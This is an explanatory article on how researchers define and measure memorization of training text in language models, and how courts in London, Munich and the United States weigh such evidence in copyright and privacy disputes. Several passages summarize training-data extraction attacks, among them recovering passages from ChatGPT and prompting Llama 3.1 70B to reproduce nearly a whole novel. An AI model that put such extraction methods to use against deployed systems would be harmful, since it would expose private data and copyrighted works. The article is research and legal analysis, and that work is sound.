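# How Legal Demands for Bright Lines Shape Machine Learning Definitions of Memorization

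## What memorization means and why courts ask about it

In machine learning, memorization means that a trained model has encoded specific pieces of its training data. A language model learns grammar, facts and style from its training text, and it may also retain some of that text nearly word for word. Researchers have studied memorization for years, at first mostly because it affects privacy and security. Courts took it up later, and in November 2025 two courts issued findings a week apart that seem hard to reconcile.

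On 4 November, the High Court of Justice held in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copies of photographs from the agency Getty Images. On 11 November, a regional court in Munich, LG München I, held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that two of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT contained the lyrics of nine German songs.

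The two cases differed in evidence as well as in statute. In Munich the claimant, the music collecting society GEMA, had asked the chatbot for the lyrics in plain words and received them in recognisable form. In London, Getty argued that a model whose making involved unlawful copying is itself an unlawful copy. It never argued that the model held its photographs, and the judge saw no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of them, although the experts agreed that it can produce near-identical copies of training images. Neither ruling is final. The Munich case is before the higher regional court, and *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists an appeal in the English case.

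### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words; 50 tokens are roughly 37 English words. Its weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine the probability it assigns to any text. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. Once training ends, the weights don't change unless someone trains the model further.

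To generate text, the model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may rate "cat" as more probable than "chair" or "moon". A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text.

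Decoding can work in two main ways. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time, apart from small effects of hardware and software. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.9 is drawn about nine times in ten, and two runs of the same prompt can diverge. Developers often control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, decoding is greedy, and at higher values less probable tokens are drawn more often.

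For anyone trying to measure memorization this is more than a technical detail, because the probabilities multiply. The generation probability of a 50-token passage, under plain sampling, is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each p is the probability of the correct token given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage appears in about 61% of runs. At 0.9 per token, which still sounds high, it appears in about one run in 200. Greedy choice would produce the passage every time in both cases, since the correct token is always the favourite. But suppose that one token in the passage has a probability of only 0.4 and a rival has 0.6, while the other 49 stand at 0.99. Greedy choice now takes the rival and never yields the exact passage. Sampling yields it in about a quarter of runs. Two laboratories could test the same model on the same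 text and report opposite results, both correctly.

The distinction between a model and a product built on it also matters in court. Products such as ChatGPT wrap a model in software that may alter prompts or filter outputs. If that software keeps a memorized passage out of the output, tests of the product will understate what is in the model's weights.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

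Lawyers and engineers have often used these three words interchangeably. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes them for a legal audience. Under its definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model. This excludes summaries and imitations of an author's style, which are not near-exact copies; stock phrases, which are not substantial portions; and sentences the model could have put together from general patterns of English, which do not come from any specific piece.

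Memorization in this sense is a property of the model and arises during training. Extraction is something a person does, namely prompting the model deliberately so that memorized training data appears in its output. Regurgitation is the reproduction of training data in an output, whether or not the user wanted it. Someone who asks for a birthday poem and unknowingly receives a published one has met with regurgitation but has extracted nothing. (Usage is not quite settled. Lemley and Cooper keep "regurgitation" for the unintentional cases. The wider sense is more practical, as a chat log seldom shows what the user was hoping for.)

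The separation bears directly on who is responsible for a copy. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it presented GPT-4 output that matched hundreds of words of a *Times* article with only scattered changes. OpenAI answered that such results came from misuse of the product. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's case by saying that anyone who measures a toothpick at the right point, and translates the number by the right scheme, can find any article in it. On this view, the copying happens when someone prompts the model, and the model is a neutral tool.

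The toothpick comparison fails because it ignores where the information comes from. Lemley and Cooper point out that Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if a user types it in. By contrast, when they and their co-workers gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. A few words of prompt cannot contain a novel, so the rest of the text must have come from the weights.

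The same procedure failed with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in the training data. Llama continued the opening with plausible text that differed from the book. Memorization thus varies from work to work within one model, so general claims about what "AI" stores are of little use. This variation also undercuts the common argument that a model is too small to contain copies of its training data. In the Getty case, an expert compared the 3.44-gigabyte file of early Stable Diffusion weights with a training dataset of about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times larger. The difference in size proves that the weights cannot hold every image, but they may still hold a few.

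Researchers study memorization through a model's outputs because nobody can currently identify the weights that encode a given page. A well-controlled extraction shows that the model has memorized the text, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester chose the wrong prompt or decoding method.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that the literature conflates technical proof of memorization with legal proof of copying. According to Lemley and Cooper, they also compare extraction to reconstructing pictures from brain scans, where a recognisable image emerges only after a separate system has interpreted the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second system, because the model under study generates the text itself. Their reply is convincing when a short prompt yields a long passage. It is less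 convincing when the prompt supplies much of the content, because the tester then has to show that the prompt does not account for the output.

### Four families of definition

Even researchers who agree that memorization is in the weights disagree about what should count as an instance of it. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey of 120 papers, found no universally accepted definition. Four families matter for the legal debate:

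- Exact extraction: the model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce it word for word.
- Approximate memorization: the output may differ from the training text, within a chosen tolerance.
- Counterfactual memorization: the measure is how much better the model performs on an example for having trained on it.
- Compression: the model has memorized a passage if, with the model's help, a description shorter than the passage is enough to recover it.

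### What the law needs to know

Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge the use of protected works for training, which concerns what developers did with their datasets and requires no theory of memorization. Measures of memorization are relevant to three other questions.

One question is whether the model itself is a copy. Under the United States Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine, for more than a transitory period. If a set of weights meets that description, every download of the model makes another copy of the work, even if no user ever asks the model for the work. American courts had not faced this question when Lemley and Cooper wrote in mid-2026.

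Courts also ask whether an output infringes. The American test is substantial similarity, meaning whether the output takes enough protected expression from the work, and courts judge this partly by how an ordinary audience responds. Memorization is supporting evidence that the resemblance came from copying and not from coincidence. Even then, the defendant may rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses after a court weighs their purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

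The remaining question, under data protection law, is whether the model is personal data. European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, a person's right to have data erased might extend to the model as well as the training dataset.

A measure that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. Satvaty and colleagues imagine a training set with the sentence "John Smith's phone number is 012345678". A model that later puts the same name and number in a different sentence has exposed his number, but a search for matching text would find no notable match. The opposite error occurs in copyright. Models often memorize the copyright notice at the front of books because it recurs in nearly the same form in so many of them. A test for exact matches will report the notice, although, as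 Lemley and Cooper observe, reproducing it is not infringement.

### Bright lines and standards

Lawyers distinguish between legal requirements written as bright lines and those written as standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a bright line because it depends only on the car's speed, which a driver can read off the dashboard and a police officer off a radar gun. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, so somebody has to judge whether a given driver met it.

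A bright line, such as a speed limit, is more certain but less accurate than a standard, such as "drive carefully". Everybody knows exactly how fast they can go, but the limit penalises a driver who does 55 on an empty road in good light and allows another to do 49 past a school in fog. The standard can get both cases right, but the drivers learn only afterwards what "carefully" required, two judges may disagree about it, and each dispute takes time and expert evidence.

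A test of memorization can be a bright line or a standard. "The model reproduces 50 consecutive tokens exactly" is a bright line that anyone with the weights, the text and an agreed decoding method can check, while "the model reproduces a substantial portion, nearly exactly" is a standard. A judge without technical training, or a company that wants to know in advance whether its model is lawful, might understandably prefer the numerical test.

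Copyright law, however, consists mostly of standards. Substantial similarity has no word count, and American courts have long held that infringement extends beyond literal repetition. Courts decide fair use by weighing factors. The definition of a copy refers to a "transitory" period without specifying a number of seconds. The Munich court, LG München I, set no numerical threshold either. It considered it enough to compare the lyrics with outputs obtained by simple prompts, provided the text was long enough, and it ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. The claim that the law demands bright lines is therefore a hypothesis, and copyright doctrine does not obviously support it.

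The demand for a fixed threshold may come from people who have to apply the law, even if no statute or judgment contains one. A model may produce a passage in 95% of attempts or in one attempt out of a thousand, but a court deciding whether the model contains a copy can only answer yes or no. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy where extraction is straightforward, and probably none where it takes thousands of attempts. "Straightforward" is a standard that doesn't specify a number of attempts, yet an expert witness has to choose one before running the test, and so does an engineer who must certify a model before release.

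## Exact extraction: reproducing training text word for word

Under exact extraction, a model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce the passage word for word. The main difficulty is defining "can", because a capable model will produce almost any text if the prompt is helpful enough. Each definition in this family therefore has to specify who chooses the prompt, what that person knows about the training data, how the decoding procedure picks tokens and how many attempts count.

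### Extraction as a privacy problem

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large language model can reproduce some of its training text word for word. Many researchers at the time assumed that these models revealed little about individual documents, because developers went through the training data only once or a few times and the finished models predicted new text, on average, almost as well as their training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. From a large pool of its output, they picked 1,800 samples to which GPT-2 gave suspiciously high probabilities, and GPT-2's developers helped them check these against the training data. More than 600 were exact copies. One extracted passage contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax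 number.

Their definition starts from the idea of an extractable string. A string s of N tokens is extractable from a model f if there is some prompt c for which s is the most probable continuation of that length:

s = arg max f(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ of N tokens

Nobody can search through all possible strings, so in practice a decoding procedure such as greedy decoding stands in for the maximum. The string is *k-eidetic memorized* if it is extractable and appears in at most k documents of the training set. (Eidetic memory is the ability to recall something after seeing it once.)

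The number k helps separate worrying cases from harmless ones. A common word appears in very many documents, and the model's ability to spell it is harmless. A phone number that appears on only one web page has k = 1, even if the page repeats it fifty times, because k counts documents, not occurrences.

A tester needs only an interface that accepts prompts and returns probabilities to extract a string in this sense, but establishing k also requires the training set or the cooperation of someone who has it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) still applies this definition, using it for passages that occur exactly once in a public training set.

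Many models will repeat a sentence when told to, so the definition, taken literally, also makes every sentence extractable from them, including one the user has just invented. Carlini and colleagues noticed this, found no simple rewording that would fix it, and avoided the problem by keeping their prompts short.

### Prompting with the true opening

The GPT-2 study proved that extraction was possible, but 600 passages out of 40 gigabytes gave almost no idea of how much the model had memorized. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, got a better estimate by using the training data to write the prompts. They split a training passage into an opening p and a continuation s, which researchers call the prefix and the suffix, and gave the model the opening. The continuation counts as memorized if

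[p ‖ s] is in the training data, and f(p) = s under greedy decoding

where ‖ means that one string directly follows the other. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number counts.

This test is now called discoverable extraction. The continuation is usually 50 tokens long, which is meant to make a coincidental match unlikely, and many later studies also use a 50-token opening. The tester must have the training text, or at least know that the passage was in it. The test is therefore more useful to a developer or an auditor than to an attacker, who would need the opening of a passage to extract the rest.

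Exact extraction was appealing largely because it can be measured on a single finished model, while some rival definitions, such as counterfactual memorization, require training hundreds or thousands of models. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google and Meta have both used exact extraction in their reports on new models.

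### Where the figure of 1% comes from

Researchers often say that language models memorize about 1% of their training data. One source is the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, but the figure generalizes poorly because of how they derived it.

The study tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model trained on The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of text. Given the first 950 tokens of a randomly chosen 1,000-token passage, GPT-J completed the last 50 correctly 7% of the time. GPT-2 XL, trained on a different dataset, did so 2% of the time. Some text, such as a run of numbers or a stock phrase, is easy for any language model to continue, so the researchers counted only what GPT-J could complete and GPT-2 XL could not. They concluded that this came to at least 1% of The Pile.

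So the 1% is a lower bound for one model on one dataset, after a deduction for predictable text. The same team also tested GPT-J on a sample that deliberately overrepresented duplicated passages, which models memorize more readily. GPT-J completed 33% of the passages in that sample when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

The rule for what counts as a match also had a large effect. For passages that occurred 100 times in the training data, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% matched text somewhere in the dataset. The decoding method made less difference in this study. Beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable, added just under two percentage points on average.

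Lengths also vary between laboratories. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) prompts with 32 tokens and checks the next 32, which is an easier target than 50. Differences between its rates and those of a 50-token study therefore partly reflect the test lengths.

### What an outsider can extract

Someone who wants to steal training data normally doesn't have the true openings. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, gave the two situations separate names. For a model with generation procedure Gen and a training set X:

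- A string x is *discoverably memorized* if [p ‖ x] is in X and Gen(p) = x. The tester must have the true opening p.
- A string x from X is *extractably memorized* if someone without access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.

At the time, researchers without the training data had extracted far less of it than discoverable extraction suggested the models had memorised. Perhaps their prompts were much worse than the true openings of training passages. Or perhaps the models had been producing training text that the researchers failed to recognise because they were checking outputs by hand with web searches.

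Nasr's team tested nine models with public training data. They prompted the models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and automatically searched the training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. They found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token passages, depending on the model, showing that the main obstacle had been recognising training text in the output.

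Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens in these outputs belonged to memorized passages. These figures are shares of the models' output, so they aren't directly comparable to the 1% for The Pile, which is a share of the training data. A model that repeatedly produced the same memorized licence text would have a high share of memorized output while revealing very little of its training data.

For GPT-J, the team could run both tests on the same 16,647 passages:

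| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Extractable** | 1,799 | 618 |
| **Not extractable** | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Even after several hundred billion tokens of output, only about a third of the discoverable passages had also appeared when the model wasn't given the true opening, though this was far more than earlier work had suggested. The 618 passages in the top right count against treating discoverable extraction as an upper limit. The test missed them even though the tester had the training data and the correct opening. Nasr and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding was the cause.

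### From one attempt to many

A single wrong token can make a greedy test fail. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the continuation correctly. At the next position the correct token ranked second, so the procedure chose the top-ranked token instead, and the output diverged from the original. If it had chosen the correct token there, it would have completed the passage, because every remaining token ranked first. With top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most probable tokens (here 40), the full continuation appears in 16.2% of attempts, so a user would need about six tries on average.

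Their alternative, probabilistic extraction, starts from the generation probability of the continuation, q, which is the product of its token probabilities under the chosen decoding procedure. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if

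1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

where p is whatever chance of success the tester decides to require.

Suppose that 49 of the 50 tokens have a probability of 0.9 each, and that the other has a probability of 0.4 and ranks second. The passage counts as "not extracted" under a greedy test, but q is 0.9⁴⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.0023. The passage therefore has an even chance of appearing within about 300 attempts (p = 0.5, n ≈ 300) and a 90% chance within about 1,000.

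Instead of making those attempts, the tester can run the true passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens. This requires the training text and either the weights or an interface that returns token probabilities. Hayes and colleagues checked the method on 250 passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the observed frequencies agreed with the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that don't write from left to right, by multiplying the probability of each token at the step where the model recovers it.

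On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence in The Pile, the greedy rate for the smaller Pythia 2.8B was 1.3%. With top-k sampling and no limit on attempts, the rate rose to 9.04%. However, if the tester requires near-certainty (p = 0.999), the probabilistic rate approaches 1.3% only after more than 169 attempts. A service that allows each user only a few attempts may therefore release less training text than its greedy rate implies.

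The choice of decoding procedure can change which of two models appears to have memorized more. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B appeared to have memorized more of the Enron sample than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data. Under probabilistic extraction, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts the researchers compared. A rule that required developers to pick the model with less measured memorization would select GPT-Neo under greedy decoding and Pythia under probabilistic extraction.

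Hayes and colleagues do not recommend values for n and p. A developer might reasonably tolerate easy extraction of a stock phrase but not even a remote chance of extracting a credit card number. Leaving the values open is scientifically sensible, but a court or regulator that wants a bright line must then choose both numbers itself.

### Two hundred books, fourteen models

A copyright claim concerns a particular work, so an average over a dataset is of little help in assessing one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others had used for training. They drew 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included popular titles, obscure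 titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

The procedure slides a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, which yields about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. In each window, the first 50 tokens serve as the prompt, and the tester computes the probability that the model generates the other 50 under top-k sampling. A continuation counts as extracted if that probability is at least 0.1%. A book's "coverage" is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

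Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the sequences in a random sample from Books3, and defendants in copyright cases have relied on such low rates to describe memorization as a rare bug. But the same model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96.3% of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

The threshold matters, but for this book the model matters more. The table gives the coverage of *Harry Potter* at three stricter thresholds, for three models that all had the book in their training data:

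| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Even if a court counted only passages that the model reproduces in at least half of attempts, it would find more than two-fifths of the novel in Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama 1 65B, the same change in threshold would reduce the share from a quarter of the book to less than a twentieth. Proving that a book was in the training data therefore does little to establish how much of it a model has memorized.

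Cooper and colleagues chose a probability threshold of one in a thousand for evidence of memorization, but they accept that copyright law may need a different threshold. Such a low probability does not necessarily make extraction impractical, because the number of attempts needed depends on the decoding procedure. In later work, members of the team found that beam search could often recover passages near this threshold, nearly word for word, in a single run.

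High coverage also doesn't mean that anyone could extract the whole book, because the sliding window feeds the model half of the text. The near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* that Lemley and Cooper cite came from a separate test. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few tokens of the first chapter and used beam search to generate the continuation. Once the opening had dropped out of the context, each prompt consisted almost entirely of the model's own earlier output. They added only the next chapter heading, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

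A word-by-word comparison of the result with the novel gave a 99.2% match, and most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. Extraction was far less complete for most of the other books in the study, but this case shows that it can return more than fragments, at least for this model and this book.

### Why success and failure are not equally informative

When a model produces 50 tokens of a training text exactly, the text may have come from the prompt, from the general predictability of language or from the weights. Extraction shows memorization only if the tester can exclude the first two. To rule them out, the tester runs the same test on similar text that the model never saw.

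The books study included such comparisons. It tested Phi 4, whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model yielded only widely quoted passages, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The study also tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable of some 62,000 continuations would appear about once in 10 quadrillion attempts. A probability of one in a thousand is so much higher that memorization is the only plausible explanation.

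*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison a requirement. A generation probability counts as evidence of memorization only if it exceeds what comparable unseen text reaches under the same procedure. This rule also fixes the flaw in the 2020 definition without requiring a list of forbidden prompts. When told to repeat sentences, a version of the open model OLMo 2 repeated unseen text as reliably as training text, so its success was not evidence of memorization.

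A failed extraction is much harder to interpret. The books study found coverage of about 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Top-k sampling can miss a memorized passage entirely, since a single correct token outside the top 40 reduces the generation probability to zero. Tests of products can also miss memorization. Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT, although an ordinary test had suggested that it memorized almost nothing.

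A model can also give a passage a probability that is too high to be a coincidence but too low for anyone ever to see the passage in its output. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a more recent novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have memorized. By this comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages with at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorized passage would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

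The 68.5% figure rests on a single comparison book, so its error rate is unknown. But it doesn't depend heavily on the exact threshold, since 55.6% of the book still passed when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times stricter. They propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that clear the matched comparison and are also nearly certain to appear within a stated number of attempts.

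If American courts disregard text that takes thousands of attempts to extract, as Lemley and Cooper expect, some of the 12.3% may not count legally.

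## How long a match must be to count as evidence

Most of the studies described so far count a match only when the model reproduces 50 tokens in a row. This threshold is meant to rule out coincidental matches, but how well it does so depends on the text and the prompt.

### Where the number came from

The convention belongs to discoverable extraction, which Cooper and colleagues credit to two groups. One, led by Katherine Lee, was studying duplicated text in training data. The other, the team of Carlini and Lee, checked 50-token continuations in a 2022 study. Both groups' papers were public by the spring of 2022, before the first prominent lawsuit over a generative model. Programmers filed that suit in November 2022 against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant. Getty Images and several groups of authors sued during 2023, and the *New York Times* sued in December of that year.

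The convention is therefore older than the copyright suits, which at most could have helped to keep it in use. It reflects a preference among researchers in this field for missing some memorized text over reporting memorization where there is none. But researchers set the number without agreeing on an error rate. Some earlier teams ran their tests on unseen text as a sanity check and found far fewer matches, but they did not use the result to decide how strong a match had to be.

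### What length can rule out

Requiring a long match is a good way to exclude common phrases, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If a model gives each correct token of an unfamiliar passage a probability of one half, it will produce the next five tokens correctly in one run out of 32, the next ten in about one run out of 1,000, and the next 50 in about one run out of a quadrillion.

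The protection is weaker when the text is predictable throughout, as in a standard software licence, where nearly every token may have a probability close to 1.

Even a long match is not evidence of memorization if the prompt contains the answer, as when a model is told to repeat a paragraph. Less obvious forms of this problem occur in research. Cooper and colleagues found that a published test based on compression also succeeded on a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training had ended.

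A 50-token rule is therefore too lenient for some text and prompts, and may be too strict for others. The alternative is to compare the results with those for similar text that the model cannot have memorized.

### The matched comparison, step by step

Cooper and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical test. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the candidates, which are passages that the tester knows or suspects were in the training data.
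2. Choose the controls, which are passages the model never saw. They should resemble the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the result. If the candidates come from Wikipedia entries written before the model's training ended, the controls can come from entries written afterwards.
3. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the score, and apply them identically to both groups. The score is usually the generation probability of the passage.
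4. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate before looking at any scores. This is the share of unseen passages that the test may wrongly report as memorized.
5. Rank the controls by score and read off the threshold that corresponds to that rate. Report a candidate as memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

The ranking relies on a conformal p-value, a statistic that places one new observation among a set of comparable ones. With N controls, it is

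p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 99 controls and the tester tolerates a false-positive rate of 5%. If two controls score at least as high as a candidate, then p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, which is below 0.05, so the tester reports memorization. If seven controls do, p = 0.08 and the tester does not report memorization. The threshold in this example is the fifth-highest control score, which a candidate must exceed, not just equal.

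The formula works because an unseen candidate's score would be equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It would land in the top five by luck 5% of the time. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, p can never fall below 0.01, and a tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999.

The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so someone who tests 10,000 unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 1% should expect about 100 false reports. It also depends on how well the controls match the candidates. If the controls are harder to predict, the threshold will be too low. Prompts that leak the answer don't invalidate the test, because they raise the scores of controls and candidates equally, and the threshold rises too.

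### Ten tokens against fifty

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia to see how much short matches overstate memorization. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 or the next 50 tokens exactly.

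With 10-token continuations, the model succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages. The certified false-positive rate was 1.84%, so the model's ability to predict ordinary text would account for about 24% of these successes. A study that tested only training passages would have counted all of them as memorization.

With 50-token continuations, the success rate on training passages fell to 0.74%, but the false-positive rate fell much further, to 0.04%. That 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The 50-token convention works well on this material, although the people who introduced it had no such measurement to support it.

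Short matches still have some value as evidence, although the 10-token result doesn't show which hits are false. On a rough reading, prediction explains about one hit in four. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities might find that persuasive for a passage known to have been in the training data, but a researcher who wants an error rate below 1% would reject it. A minimum length that suits one purpose may therefore be wrong for another, even if everybody agrees on the measurements.

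Greedy decoding gives only a yes-or-no result, so the team also compared generation probabilities. At 10 tokens, unseen passages often scored so high that a training passage counted only if its probability exceeded a calibrated threshold of 0.95. At 50 tokens, the threshold was about 0.000009. With the false-positive rate held at about 0.1%, 2.64% of training passages were above the baseline at 50 tokens, compared with 1.06% at 10 tokens. The longer test therefore finds more memorization at the same error rate, even though the shorter test produces higher raw counts.

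A fixed probability threshold has the same weakness as a fixed length. The threshold of one in a thousand that Cooper's team used in its earlier study of books would be far too low for these 10-token passages and higher than necessary for the 50-token ones.

### Testing a single book

A copyright dispute usually concerns one book, so there is no population of similar books to sample from. For such disputes, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold for the older book at the highest score in a newer, unseen book by the same author.

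*The Da Vinci Code* was one of four books they tested this way with Llama 3.1 70B. The newer books used as controls can quote older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very probably memorized. Before testing, the researchers traced such quotations to older sources and removed them from the controls.

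The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They are this low because even a good model assigns almost no probability to any particular 50 tokens of new prose. By this standard, a passage with a generation probability of one in a billion is strong evidence of memorization, since that is at least a trillion times the best score in the unseen book.

Coverage was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost zero for *Killer Instinct*, in which only one passage met the threshold. The *Killer Instinct* result is reassuring because a threshold set too low would probably have counted much more of that book.

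This version of the test has no certified false-positive rate because it uses only one control per book. Removing quotations also lowers the threshold, so a tester who removed too much would overstate memorization. But coverage was still 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for Coates's book with thresholds 100,000 times stricter, which suggests that moderate errors in the threshold would not change the overall finding.

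For some works, no good control can exist. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, for example, so there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by him to compare with the old ones. A tester can still use recent mysteries by other writers or general English prose, but these support a weaker claim, and an expert witness would have to explain the choice. A matched comparison is better evidence than a fixed length such as 50 tokens, but it is less of a bright line because choosing a suitable control takes judgment.

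### Memorized but out of reach

With thresholds this low, a tester can show that a model has memorized a passage that nobody could ever extract from it by sampling. The narrower definition of extractable memorization that Cooper and colleagues propose therefore has two conditions. For a fixed extraction procedure, a budget of n attempts and a tolerated chance of failure δ, a passage is extractably memorized if

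- its score clears the threshold from a matched comparison, and
- the procedure produces the passage within n attempts with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Besides repeated sampling, a version of beam search also qualifies as the procedure, since it can recover some improbable passages with about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers set n at 100,000 and δ at 5%. At those values, a passage must have a generation probability of at least 0.00003 to count as extractable by sampling. The threshold for memorization was 10⁻²¹, more than sixteen orders of magnitude lower. Passages between the two thresholds are memorized but not extractable.

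Earlier definitions let a tester treat whether the weights contain information about a work and whether users are likely to receive its text as one question. The first condition is enough to show that the weights contain the information. Showing that users are likely to receive the text requires the second condition as well, and therefore a budget of attempts. A court would have to choose that budget itself, based on how people use the product and what attempts cost them.

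### Text the model supposedly never saw

In 2025, groups led by Ken Ziyu Liu and John Morris argued that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because models can complete, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. If they are right, a defendant could respond to even a long match by saying that the model might have produced the passage without training on it.

Cooper and colleagues reply that these studies do not account for near-duplicates. Suppose researchers remove a speech from a dataset, but a newspaper's transcript with different punctuation remains. The model can still learn the speech from the transcript. A search for the exact wording will find nothing, and the researchers will wrongly classify the speech as unseen. Cooper and colleagues adopt a stricter rule, under which a passage counts as unseen only if every passage of the same length in the training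 data differs from it by more than a chosen tolerance.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much the matching rule can matter. The study searched two public collections of web text, together more than 8 trillion tokens, for long passages of copyrighted books that models had reproduced. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were absent when the search required an exact match, but only about 13% were absent when it ignored capitalization and punctuation.

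Cooper and colleagues add that the objection goes too far even when the text really is unseen. A model's ability to complete some unseen passages under one procedure is a reason to measure how often that happens and set the threshold accordingly, but it doesn't invalidate a match that is billions of times more probable than anything in the controls.

Because of the near-duplicate problem, a successful extraction can show that the model learned a passage, but not which copy it learned from. In a lawsuit over pirated books, the defendant may say that the text came from quotations on the web. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 test books in at least one of two pirated collections, but also found that models reproduced more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads. Popular books are both widely quoted and widely pirated, so neither finding shows where the model got the text.

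### The dispute over five-word matches

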